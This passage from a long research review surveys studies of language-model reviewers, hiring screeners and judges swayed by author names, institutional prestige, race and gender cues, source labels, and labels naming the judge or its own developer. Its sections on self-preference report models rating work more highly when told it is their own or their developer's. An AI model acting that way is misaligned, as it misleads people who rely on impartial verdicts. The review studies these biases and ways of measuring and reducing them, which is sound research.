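All of these reviewers had accepted an anonymous invitation, so the name could not have affected who agreed to review. In other groups, the invitation named the author. The people who agreed to review Inoua's paper after seeing his name were milder, and their recommendations did not differ significantly from those on the anonymous paper. An unknown author may therefore lose less in practice than the table suggests, because the harshest reviewers decline.

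Numbering the reviewers' recommendations from 1 for rejection to 4 for acceptance allows a rough comparison with the models. Smith's name raised the average by 0.8 points over the anonymous version, or about 27% of the scale's range. The largest bonus in the other experiment, Gemma's for a famous man, was 8% of its scale. But Huber and colleagues used one unpublished paper and one laureate, while the models rated papers already revised and accepted by journals, which may have left less room for doubt.

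The effects also differed in direction. On the same numbering, Inoua's name lowered the human reviewers' average by 0.3 points, whereas Claude was the only model that rated invented authors below anonymous ones, and the difference was slight. Some of the drop among human reviewers may have come from what they inferred from Inoua's surname.

### A stranger from Harvard

A model that reacts to "Vernon Smith" must have learned something about him. It can react to "Harvard" without having learned anything about the author, because the university's reputation carries over to him or her. The difference matters for Tarnby because the model may have learned nothing about Tarnby's owner but would recognize a well-known parent company named on the letterhead.

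Scientists seem to care less about institutions than about Nobel laureates. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, and varied the author's country and university. They found only weak evidence that either affected the ratings. In the four-model experiment, Gemma gave a famous person about three times the bonus it gave MIT, while Claude rewarded MIT but not fame. The effects of fame and institution can't be entirely separated, because a model that has learned about a famous economist has probably also learned where that economist works.

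Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, isolated the effect of the institution by using invented authors. They took ten papers from *PNAS*, a leading general science journal, and presented each under 40 invented names. They placed these authors at Harvard or Stanford, or at a much less prestigious public university in the same state (Bridgewater State or California State University, Stanislaus). GPT-4o mini played an editor and a specialist reviewer. With 50 repeats, five prompts and some anonymous runs, the study produced 402,500 responses. The paper was last revised in August 2026, but the responses date from December 2024 to February 2025 and come from the same model that Pataranutaporn and colleagues used.

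Howell and colleagues ran 65 statistical tests. At the usual 5% threshold, that would give a 96% chance of at least one false alarm if there were no real effects. They therefore applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence for each result as the number of tests grows.

| Effect of a low-prestige university | Size | Survives correction |
|---|---|---|
| Editor's quality score, physical sciences | −0.5% | Yes |
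| Editor's quality score, biological sciences | −1.1% | Yes |
| Editor's quality score, social sciences | −1.7% | Yes |
| Reviewer's quality score, physical sciences | −0.5% | Yes |
| Reviewer's quality score, biological sciences | −1.1% | No |
| Reviewer recommends rejection, all fields | +0.5 points | No |

The penalty is consistent but tiny. A social science paper that would have scored 85 out of 100 with Harvard's name on it scores about a point and a half lower with a low-prestige university's name. One effect on rejections did survive. The rejection rate for women relative to men was 1.6 percentage points higher at low-prestige universities than at prestigious ones.

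The rejection results are weak evidence about harder cases, because all ten papers had already passed review at a selective journal, and the model playing editor never rejected a physical or social science paper under any name. Howell and colleagues expect the penalty to be larger for borderline papers, but they didn't test any. Their expectation is plausible, given how jurors and models behaved in close cases.

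The researchers' main finding, that revealing the author's identity cut the reviewer's rejections by roughly a quarter, is weaker than it looks. The rejection rate was 8.2% for anonymous papers and 6.7% overall. But there were only 500 anonymous responses to that prompt, so the difference amounts to seven or eight rejections, which chance alone could easily produce. Removing a name also doesn't guarantee that a paper is anonymous, since GPT-4o mini recognised who wrote six of the ten papers before the researchers reworded the titles and abstracts.

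### Bias below the stated score

Whole-number scores may hide a reviewer's small preferences, because most are too small to change the score. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) looked for such hidden preferences. They gave nine models 252 papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, and attributed each paper to authors at eight highly ranked universities and eight lower-ranked ones. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and most are small.

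For seven of the models, the researchers could also read the probability that the model assigned to each possible score, and calculated:

**Weighted score** = sum of (each possible score × its probability)

Suppose a model gives a paper from the University of Lagos a 70% chance of a 6 and a 30% chance of a 7. The model states a score of 6, and the average weighted by those probabilities is 6.3. If the same paper from MIT gets 60% and 40%, the stated score is still 6, but the weighted average is 6.4.

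The table shows how often each kind of university came out ahead when the same accepted paper carried both. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Model | Stated score: higher-ranked ahead | Stated score: lower-ranked ahead | Weighted score: higher-ranked ahead | Weighted score: lower-ranked ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 68.6% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% | 1.1% | 56.8% | 27.7% |
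| Mistral Small | 14.0% | 5.5% | 65.3% | 29.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7% | 9.8% | 49.8% | 29.6% |

Macharla Vasu and colleagues go too far in concluding that the weighted scores reveal a much stronger bias. When Ministral's stated scores differed, they favoured the higher-ranked university 74% of the time, and its weighted scores did so 72% of the time. The weighted scores broke nearly all the ties, but the split was no more lopsided. They also count a lead of 0.01 points as a win. The paper suggests that later training may have masked the bias without removing it, but rounding to whole numbers would hide preferences this small whether or not training had taught the model to conceal them.

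The finding is still useful because an auditor who can read the probabilities could detect an adjudicator's small preference even in cases that aren't close enough for that preference to change the verdict.

Some reviews mentioned the university. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite wrote that the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints", and another review called an affiliation with Carnegie Mellon "a good sign". Gemini's stated scores favoured highly ranked universities more than any other model's did, but its reviews never mentioned one. An author from MIT could not tell from Gemini's comments that the affiliation had helped.

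This experiment doesn't isolate prestige as well as Howell's does. The higher-ranked universities were in the United States, Britain, Germany, Switzerland and China, while the lower-ranked ones included some in Nigeria, Ethiopia, Zimbabwe and Vietnam. The researchers also chose author names to match each university's country, so some of the effect may come from the country or the name.

### Newer models

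At least some of the models released since then still react to reputation. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 600 submissions to ICLR's 2026 conference to five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. Each model rated a paper from 0 to 10, first without an author, then with an author described as little published, mid-career or "well known in the field, with over 100,000 citations". Four of the five models rated papers 0.2 to 0.6 points higher with the most established author than with the least established. The difference for Claude Opus 5 was 0.5 points.

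Zhao and colleagues described the authors without naming them, so the models didn't need to know anyone from pretraining. The reputation was in the file, as the irrelevant facts were in most of the court experiments, so the result shows only that capable models give weight to a reputation they are told about. We still don't know whether GPT-5.6 Sol would give any extra credit for a famous economist's name alone.

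Two other studies from 2026 found no favouritism, though neither is strong evidence against it. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large. Qwen's average score was 7.43 for anonymous papers, 7.44 for prestigious authors and 7.38 for obscure ones, and Pixtral's scores varied just as little. Prestige didn't make either model more likely to overlook errors. The difference from the nine-model audit may be due to the choice of models, or to whole-number scores that hide small differences.

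The other study, *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), had a model score finance and accounting papers with the authors' names visible. It found that the authors' standing did not explain the information in the scores. But the researchers never changed the names, and the authors' records didn't predict publication in their sample. The model could have given every famous author a small bonus without that analysis detecting it.

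### Whether reputation is evidence

A reviewer might defend the bonus. No reading of a paper is perfectly reliable, and an author's earlier work says something about what the reading may have missed. The sensible estimate would then combine the two:

**Estimate** = w × (score from reading the paper) + (1 − w) × (average score of papers by similar authors)

The weight on the reading, w, is between 0 and 1, and is higher when the reading is more reliable. Suppose a paper reads like a 5, and that papers by famous economists average 7 while other papers average 5. If w is 0.9, the paper deserves 5.2 with a famous economist's name on it and 5.0 without.

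Howell and colleagues reject this defence for their own experiment. They argue that the affiliation carried no information about the work because the text was identical under every affiliation. They are right, because they assigned the affiliations at random, but the model had no access to that fact. In ordinary submissions, an affiliation can be informative even after a careful reading. A reviewer can't tell from a paper whether its authors tried twenty analyses and reported the best one, and might reasonably trust some laboratories more than others on that point.

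There is also evidence that reputation predicts quality, or at least predicts what reviewers think of papers whose authors they can't see. Zhao and colleagues compared human ratings of submissions to the 2026 conference that had been posted online before reviewing began with ratings of those that hadn't. Reviewing was officially anonymous, but reviewers could find out who wrote the posted papers. They sorted institutions into ten tiers and averaged the tiers across each paper's authors. From the bottom tier to the top, ratings rose by about 0.45 points for papers that hadn't been posted and by 0.64 for those that had. Most of the link between institution and rating therefore existed even when the names were probably hidden. Visibility added at most about 0.19 points, and perhaps less, because authors choose which papers to post early.

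So a small bonus can be defensible as a guess about quality, but the effect Huber and colleagues observed is much harder to defend. Reviewers shown Smith's name answered all six of the journal's standard questions more favorably, including whether the figures and tables were appropriate. His record might be evidence that the analysis was honest, but the reviewers could see the tables for themselves. Huber and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing spreads to everything connected with it.

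Reputation also comes partly from earlier reviews. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1968 that eminent scientists get too much credit for their work and unknown ones too little. If reviewers accept a paper partly because of its author, the acceptance adds to the author's record, which the next reviewer treats as independent evidence.

A model may also be wrong about someone's record. Howell and colleagues asked another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to write CVs for their invented authors. It gave those at Harvard and Stanford nearly four times as many citations as those at the other two universities, and was far more likely to give them tenure, but tenure is actually more common at less research-intensive institutions. If the average in the second half of the formula is wrong, a reviewer would do better to leave it out.

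Even an accurate bonus for a famous author can become too large when several people apply it. If two reviewers each add 0.2 points and the editor, who also knows the name, adds another 0.2 to their average, the paper gets twice the bonus it should. An editor who wants to count reputation could instead have the model score the anonymous paper and then add a fixed amount for the author's record. The record would count only once, and a rejected author could find out how much it had affected the score. A tribunal could treat a company's record the same way, by keeping it out of the model's first reading and admitting it only as evidence that both sides can dispute.

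## Hiring models told to ignore an applicant's name

Most job applicants, unlike famous economists, have no public record that could be in a model's training data. Their names can still affect a hiring decision by suggesting sex or ethnicity, just as the signature of Tarnby's owner could affect the decision in the chairs case.

### The paired-résumé audit

The standard test comes from a 2003 paper by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. They sent employers résumés that differed only in the applicant's name, using some names common among Black Americans and others common among White Americans. Researchers now run the test with a language model in place of the employer. The test usually compares two real names with each other rather than with a placeholder, so it can show a gap but not whether the model rewards one group or penalises the other.

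In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) applied the idea to advice by asking GPT-4 for numbers, such as what to offer the seller of a used car, what salary to offer a new lawyer, or how likely a player was to win a chess match. They ran every combination of 40 names and 42 prompts 100 times, for a total of 168,000 answers. Names common among White people and men generally got better numbers, and names common among Black women got the worst. Five other models, including GPT-4o, gave similar results.

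Describing the item or person in more detail didn't reliably help. For house purchases, it created a racial gap, and some GPT-4 answers included the explicit assumption that a White seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. Giving a relevant number worked much better. When the prompt included a car's guidebook value of $15,000, the suggested offers were almost identical whatever the seller's name, but the chairs contract includes no such number.

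Other audits have found bias in the opposite direction. Salinas and colleagues cite two, by Tamkin and colleagues (2023) and Gaebler and colleagues (2024), in which models favoured minorities. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that models preferred Black applicants to White ones and women to men. They also cite a large audit by An and colleagues (2025) that found race and gender gaps of only 1% to 2%.

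GPT-4o leaned in opposite directions in the two main studies, so the type of question may explain the reversal. When a model estimates a price or a salary, it may reproduce inequalities described in its training text, but when it decides who gets an interview, it may reflect its developer's efforts to prevent discrimination against minorities. Neither study tested this explanation. But a tribunal shouldn't assume that a model which leans one way when it screens applicants will lean the same way when it divides $80,000.

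### A first name shared with a public figure

Salinas and colleagues paired first names common among Black Americans with the surname Washington. They left out Denzel because "Denzel Washington" would have evoked the actor.

A first name alone can have a similar effect. *You are grounded!* (Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord, 2020) tested which word GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, predicted would come next after the start of a sentence. When the text mentioned a CNN report and ended in "Donald", the largest version gave "Trump" a probability of 99%. When the text introduced Donald as the writer's best friend, the probability was still 34%.

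The first name brought up associations with the politician as well as his surname. Shwartz and colleagues had the model continue the phrase "Donald is a" and used a second program to rate how negative the results were. The results for Donald scored 0.55, compared with an average of 0.33 for all names. They also gave other models short passages about two people, asked a question, and then swapped the two names. One model, RoBERTa-large, changed its answer in about 10% of swaps overall but in 35% of those involving the name Hillary. Further training on a different reading test cut the rate for Hillary to 17%.

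Shwartz and colleagues warn that a CV screener might reject an applicant called Donald for this reason, though they didn't test one. Their models date from 2018 and 2019, and newer ones are much better at working out from context which Donald a text is about. A weaker association could remain, but neither of the two newer audits measured it. A researcher could easily test for it by signing Tarnby's emails "Donald Marsh" in half of the runs and "Douglas Marsh" in the other half.

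### Four instructions and a realistic employer

Two studies from 2023 suggested that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove race and gender bias. Karvonen and Marks tested whether this held when the prompt was more like a real employer's. They took more than 100 real résumés from IT workers, varied the names, and asked models whether to interview each applicant.

Every prompt contained one of four instructions. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and the longest was a three-paragraph statement about fairness. Another explicitly banned discrimination in favour of historically disadvantaged groups as well as against them.

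With a simple prompt, the models treated the groups almost equally. Karvonen and Marks then added the name of an employer, such as Meta, the job locations and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The gap came back, although the instructions hadn't changed. In GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from about 1 percentage point or less to between 6.6 and 8.9 points in favour of Black applicants. Gender gaps also appeared but were generally smaller.

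The gap was about as large after the researchers deleted the part of Meta's page that praises diversity, so that part probably doesn't explain the direction of the bias.

A simpler explanation is that the longer prompt made the models stricter. When a model accepts nearly everyone, few applicants are close enough to the cutoff for a name to matter. Mistral Small accepted 87% of applicants with the simple prompt and 40% with Meta's details. The added strictness probably accounts for some of the change in the racial gap, but not all of it. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted about 82% of applicants both under one instruction with the simple prompt and under another with Meta's details, but the gap was 1.4 points in the first case and 7.5 in the second.

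None of the four instructions was reliably the best. Mistral's gap was 4 points under the one that banned favouritism in both directions and 13 to 15 under the others, but Gemini's gap under that instruction was 11 points, close to its largest. Every run included an instruction, so the results show how much bias remained, but not what share an instruction removed.

Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer removed Gemini's racial gap almost completely. The gap returned, at about 7 points, when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of applicants. Karvonen and Marks say the bias disappeared with reasoning in every model they tested this way, but in their figures GPT-4o still favoured Black applicants by 3 to 5 points under every instruction.

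Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the name changed, and found no mention of race or gender in its written reasons. In one pair, the model accepted "Tamika Williams", saying that her skills from government work were transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, giving his lack of experience at a modern technology company as one reason.

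### Editing the model's internal activity

Karvonen and Marks instead changed what happens inside the model. As a model reads, each of its layers turns every word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers called an activation. Researchers can treat an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and they have found that many concepts correspond to a direction in that space.

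To find a direction for race, they ran the model on invented scenarios about Black and White people and averaged the activations for each group. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each number by how much it normally varies, and scaled the result to a length of 1. This gives the direction *u*. They then found how far along *u* each group's average lies, and took the midpoint, *b*. While the model reads a résumé, a program moves every activation *v* to that midpoint:

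**Edited activation** = *v* − (*v·u* − *b*) × *u*

Here *v·u* is the activation's position along *u*. If the two groups average 5 and 1, the midpoint is 3, so an activation at 4.6 moves back by 1.6. Its position in every direction at right angles to *u* stays the same. The program does this for race and gender, at every word and in every layer. Moving activations to zero instead of the midpoint made the Gemma-3 models stop giving valid answers.

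The method requires access to the model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks could use it only on open-weight models. The table shows the racial gap in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. A positive number means the model favoured Black applicants. The last column shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, before and after editing.

| Model | Simple prompt | Meta's details | Meta's details, edited | MMLU |
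|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 73.2% → 69.5% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 77.3% → 76.2% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 75.7% → 75.2% |

Editing nearly eliminated the gap in all four models. It also worked on a cue that the researchers hadn't used to find the direction. They added membership of an alumni network to anonymous résumés, either at a historically Black college or at a mostly White university in the same city. Mistral and Gemma-3 12B favoured the Black college's alumni by 7.6 points. After editing, they favoured the mostly White university's alumni by 1 and 2 points respectively. The models had apparently inferred race from the college and represented it much as they did when they inferred it from a name.

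Editing closed the racial gap in Gemma-3 12B's decisions but also raised its acceptance rates, from 48% for White applicants and 59% for Black applicants to 67% for both. Correcting bias alone should have left the rate between 48% and 59%, so the edit must have changed something else as well, although Karvonen and Marks say that such changes mainly reflect the correction of bias. Running the same résumés without names would have shown which acceptance rate was right, because equal treatment doesn't guarantee that a model decides as it would have without the names. A tribunal's model could likewise treat Walmart and "Company A" identically after an edit and still award every supplier too much.

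### How a cue reaches the score

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) used similar methods on models that grade answers from 1 to 10. They added one of seven kinds of irrelevant cue to each answer without changing its content. A prestige cue was a label such as "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" in front of the answer, and an authority cue was an academic-looking citation.

Unfavourable cues changed scores far more than favourable ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, a label naming an outdated model lowered the score by 0.38 points on average, while one naming a strong model raised it by about 0.01. The unfavourable authority cue lowered the score by 0.79 points, and the favourable one raised it by 0.02. The strongest cue, a note that most reviewers had disliked the answer, lowered the score by 1.56 points.

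Adding a cue to an answer shifted the model's activations. The shift became clearer in later layers, and each kind of cue spanned about three to five directions. Xu and colleagues then tested whether these directions could affect the score, using three kinds of unfavourable cue. Adding the main direction to the activation for an answer without a cue lowered its score as the cue would have. Subtracting it from the activation for an answer with the cue brought the score back close to normal. Random changes of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect.

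This is good evidence that moving along the direction is enough to change a score. Xu and colleagues do not claim that it is the only way a cue affects the judge. They estimated the directions only from cases where the cue had shifted the score by at least two points, so the directions may describe weaker reactions less well.

The cues seem to share some internal mechanisms. A direction found for one kind of cue had less than half as much effect on another kind as that kind's own direction, but about three to four times as much as a random direction. An edit aimed at prestige might therefore also change how a judge responds to citations, which an adjudicator sometimes needs to take seriously.

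The directions might be more useful to a tribunal as a warning system. Xu and colleagues used them to predict when a cue would lower an answer's score by at least a point, testing on three sets of questions not used to find the directions. Given one affected and one unaffected judgment, the predictor identified the affected one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that read only the text.

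### Told not to think about aquariums

None of this shows what happens inside a model when the prompt tells it to disregard something. An experiment in Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer. Researchers asked Claude models to write a particular sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". They then measured how strongly the model's activations pointed in the direction for that word.

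In every model tested, the signal was weaker when models were told not to think about the word, but it was still above its normal level. This resembles a juror who keeps checking for the thought they are trying to suppress, but the likely cause is simpler. The instruction contains the word, and parts of the model routinely copy information from earlier words to later ones. The researchers suggest that an instruction to think about something marks it as worth attending to, and that the opposite instruction marks it as less so.

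A trace of a concept inside a model doesn't have to affect what the model writes. In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the trace of even a word they had been told to think about faded to its normal level by the last layer. But that word, "aquariums", was unrelated to the sentence they were writing, whereas Walmart's reputation is relevant to guessing who caused a delay. The experiment also measured a single word rather than a body of knowledge. Still, it suggests that a tribunal should avoid listing the things it wants ignored. It would be better to write "ignore anything you know about the parties" than "ignore Walmart's reputation for squeezing suppliers", which puts the accusation into the prompt.

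### Training judges against bias

Developers can also try to train the bias out. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built a test called JudgeBiasBench, in which a judge chooses between a better and a worse answer. They added one of 12 kinds of misleading cue, such as invented citations or a confident tone in the worse answer, and measured:

**Bias sensitivity** = choices that were right without the cue and wrong with it ÷ all choices that were right without the cue

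Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.2%, the best of the 11 judges that give verdicts in words, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 35.2%. These scores include some random changes in the judges' choices. With the cues, 384 of Claude's right choices became wrong and 291 of its wrong choices became right, but the formula includes only the first number.

In the race and gender tests, the better answer began with a statement such as "I am black" or "I am a woman". OpenAI's o4-mini switched away from 25.5% of its correct choices in the race test and 18.9% in the gender test. Some of these switches may not reflect prejudice, because a sentence about the writer is an odd way to begin an answer about decimals. Adding "I am left-handed" to the same answers would have shown how much of the effect came from irrelevance.

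Zhou and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on pairs of answers in which the worse one often carried a misleading cue, and rewarded the model for choosing the better one. Its bias sensitivity fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without the cues lowered it to 20.7%, so about 40% of the improvement came from general practice at judging.

The model trained with cues was more robust but did slightly worse than the model trained without them on all four general tests of judging, by 0.7 to 3.7 percentage points. Training on more data with cues mostly widened this gap.

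A more serious concern is that the model may have learned to treat the cues as evidence against an answer. After training, it chose correctly 72.1% of the time without cues and 77.4% of the time with them. A model that ignored the cues should do about equally well with and without them. In both the training data and the test, most of the cues favoured the worse answer, so counting them against an answer would improve accuracy. Filtering the test pairs may also have made the versions with cues easier, although the untrained model did worse on them. Zhou and colleagues could settle the matter by putting the invented citation or the confident tone in the better answer half of the time.

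None of the 12 cues was the name of a famous person or company. If a developer added one, such as Walmart, and always attached it to the side with the weaker case, the model might learn to rule against Walmart.

### From a gender direction to a famous company

Race and gender are unusually easy to edit. Karvonen and Marks could average many examples from each of two groups, which cancelled out most of the differences among people within each group. But there is only one Walmart, so subtracting the average activation for other retailers from Walmart's would give a direction that combined the company's size, its home state, its reputation with suppliers and everything else that sets it apart. It would also be unclear where to move the activation, because no midpoint between Walmart and other retailers represents a company the model has never heard of.

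A model's knowledge of Walmart probably spans several directions too, since even a label like "GPT-2:" did. Removing only part of that knowledge could make the outcome worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Walmart's reputation as a hard bargainer raises Tarnby's award by 6 points and its reputation for good record-keeping lowers it by 6, so the name has no net effect. An edit that removes only the first association would then lower Tarnby's award by 6 points.

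The model may also need some of what the edit removes. A hiring model can do its job without knowing an applicant's race, but an adjudicator has to keep track of which company ordered the chairs and know what a large retailer would normally put in a purchase order. An edit strong enough to remove what the model knows about Walmart might make it worse at both, and a general knowledge test like MMLU probably wouldn't reveal this.

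Even for race, the method doesn't always work this well. Karvonen and Marks describe a 2025 study in which Nguyen and Tan removed racial information from two smaller models. The edit cut the bias by only about half and transferred poorly to prompts with different wording.

A tribunal trying this on Walmart would have to measure the name's effect on many files, before and after the edit, and check that awards against "Company A" stayed the same. It would also need access to the model's internals. A court that uses Learned Hand's tool would depend on the developers of the underlying models to make the edit.

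## Judges of texts relabelled with a different author

Every email in the chairs file is labelled with an author, its sender. Researchers have changed such labels on many kinds of text besides economics papers.

### A statement about Taiwan

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns and the war in Ukraine. The same models then rated their agreement with every statement ten times, once without a source and nine times under labels such as "a person", "a person from China" or the name of a model.

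When the statements were shown without a source, the four models nearly always agreed with one another, and average agreement was above 90%. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered agreement in all four. The largest drop, about 6 percentage points, was in DeepSeek, the only Chinese model. On international relations, DeepSeek's agreement fell by 24 points and Grok's by 14.

One of Grok's statements supported recognising Taiwan as an independent state. DeepSeek gave it 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". DeepSeek's explanation was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China.

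Germani and Spitale call the pattern anti-Chinese bias, but they attribute it to the models expecting people to agree with their governments. Their other examples support this explanation. Grok rated its agreement with a statement in favour of universal public healthcare at 95% when the statement came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from the USA". On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese people. The models may have been answering a different question, whether such a person would say such a thing, to which 0% is a sensible answer.

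*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) describes a preregistered test of this idea on newer models, which rated the strength of political arguments from 0 to 1. GPT-6 Sol rated an argument based on national security 0.36 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans. For an argument based on civil rights, the ratings were 0.74 and 0.72 respectively. A general preference for one organisation should have produced a similar gap for both arguments. The obvious explanation is that a national security argument does not fit an anti-war group, but Sol might also have treated the Republicans as better informed about security. GPT-4o showed only small effects of this kind, so newer models are not obviously less affected.

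### Human and machine authors

In 1947 the French writer Raymond Queneau published *Exercises in Style*, which tells one story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. For *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) had 14 models rewrite the story in 30 of those styles. Each model then compared Queneau's version, in English translation, with a machine's version and chose the better example of the style. The texts had no author labels, correct labels or swapped labels. In a separate experiment, 13 models and 556 people made the same choice, with GPT-4 as the only machine author.

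The table shows how often each group chose the machine's version.

| Labels | 14 models, all machine versions | 13 models, GPT-4's versions | People, GPT-4's versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 49.4% | 55.3% |
| Correct | 39.9% | 29.8% | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 65.7% | 64.1% | 61.5% |
| Swapped minus correct | 25.8 points | 34.3 points | 13.7 points |

The last row compares two opposite sets of labels, so the difference it shows is larger than the effect of adding labels to an unlabelled pair. For the fourteen models, the machine's version lost about 15 points with correct labels and gained about 11 with swapped labels.

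The shift was about as large when Haverals and Martin replaced the labels naming Queneau with "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". A famous author's name, which influenced the reviewers of economics papers, therefore doesn't seem to explain the shift here. The shift remained even when the label described the machine as "an award-winning AI".

One of the styles required avoiding the letter "e", which anyone can check. Queneau's translator managed it, while GPT-4's version contained nine. The models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 runs when it was correctly labelled and in 23 of 36 when it was labelled as human-written. People's choices of it fell from 12 of 31 to 6 of 33. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the people were checking the rule and many of the models weren't.

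*Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that source cues biased people's judgments of fallacies more than they biased models' judgments.

Current models still prefer human authors, though the preference looks much smaller when they give marks. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon mark 90 machine-written texts out of 10, changing only the filename. Texts scored 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under names like "Document_from_Claude" than under names like "Document_from_Sergey". This result may not conflict with the literary study, because a slight preference can decide a close choice, as it did between identical products.

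### Work credited to the judge

Researchers have long suspected that models favour their own writing, but differences in style and quality could explain such a preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the differences in style by having ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each pick 20 story ingredients from 200 ready-made sentences. The models then rated one another's selections on a 7-point scale.

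Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average marks. That preference disappeared once Chae and colleagues adjusted for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks.

A preference returned when the researchers took selections that a judge had rated about equally and described each one as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Selections with the first label scored 0.43 points higher than those with the second, and whether the label was true made no significant difference. Six judges both raised their marks for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised marks for work labelled as its own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered marks for work labelled as another model's.

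The label's effect varied by criterion. In a second test, on research proposals marked out of 10, the label raised the overall mark by 0.20 and the novelty mark by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility mark by 0.12.

*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that models were more likely to stick to a moral judgment when the prompt presented it as their own earlier one. The effect depended on the word "your" and was weaker in newer models. A tribunal might create this situation by accident, for example by having a model draft an award in one session and check it in another. Asking the model to check "this draft" would be safer than asking it to check "your draft".

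### Work credited to the judge's developer

Popov also tested whether judges favour the name of their own developer's model. He wrote four documents, which he never put online, and had each judge mark each document 152 times under each of six filenames. Using the name of the judge's own model family instead of the names of the two rival models changed the mark by −0.04 for GPT, −0.10 for Claude and +0.05 for Gemini, which are all too small to matter much in practice.

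An audit that reported only Claude's small average change would have missed large effects in both directions. Claude marked a sample exam answer 0.75 points higher when it was labelled with Claude's own name, but marked a book extract and an article on chess 0.56 and 0.49 points lower. Four documents are too few to show why the exam answer was different.

The effect of a label also depends on how the text reaches the model. When Popov included the exam answer in the prompt, labelling it as Claude's raised its average mark from 3.56 with no name to 4.25. When he had Claude open the answer as an uploaded file, the same label lowered the mark from 4.77 to 4.49. He tried this with only one model and one document, but it is a good reason to test an adjudicator with the software and file format that the tribunal will use.

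The evidence of favouritism is stronger in older models. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to write one of two names after each word in lists of good and bad words. GPT-4o associated OpenAI with the good words and Google with the bad ones 98% of the time when told in the prompt that it was ChatGPT, and 10% of the time when told that it was Google's Gemini.

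Word lists are a long way from decisions, so the researchers also posed as managers asking for advice. In one scenario, GPT-4o rated the safety of a hospital chatbot on a 7-point scale:

| | Chatbot runs on GPT | Chatbot runs on Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o told it is ChatGPT | 4.77 | 4.61 |
| GPT-4o told it is Gemini | 4.57 | 5.12 |

GPT-4o's preference reversed with the identity it was given. Training might have made one product seem safer, but that can't explain the reversal. Across all scenarios, which included hiring someone who had praised one of the models, the responses favoured the option linked to the assigned identity 65.6% of the time.

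Telling the models to be "neutral and unbiased" lowered that figure to 64.9%. An impartial judge would score 50%, so the instruction removed less than 5% of the effect. However, the instruction was vague and didn't mention developers, and Lehr and colleagues tried it in only half of the scenarios.

Leaving the model's identity out of the prompt may work better. When GPT-4o was not told who it was, it showed no significant preference for its own name over its rivals' names. A newer model may be able to identify its developer without being told, so a tribunal would have to check whether it can. A version of the chairs test with OpenAI as the buyer should therefore also vary what the prompt includes about the model's developer.

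### Whether the reasons mention the label

Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations from the literary study, in which the same model explained its choice between the same two passages with the labels swapped. The model chose a different passage in 32.5% of the pairs. Given the overall shift of 25.8 points, about 29% of the choices moved towards the passage labelled human and about 3% moved away from it, so random changes of mind explain few of the switches.

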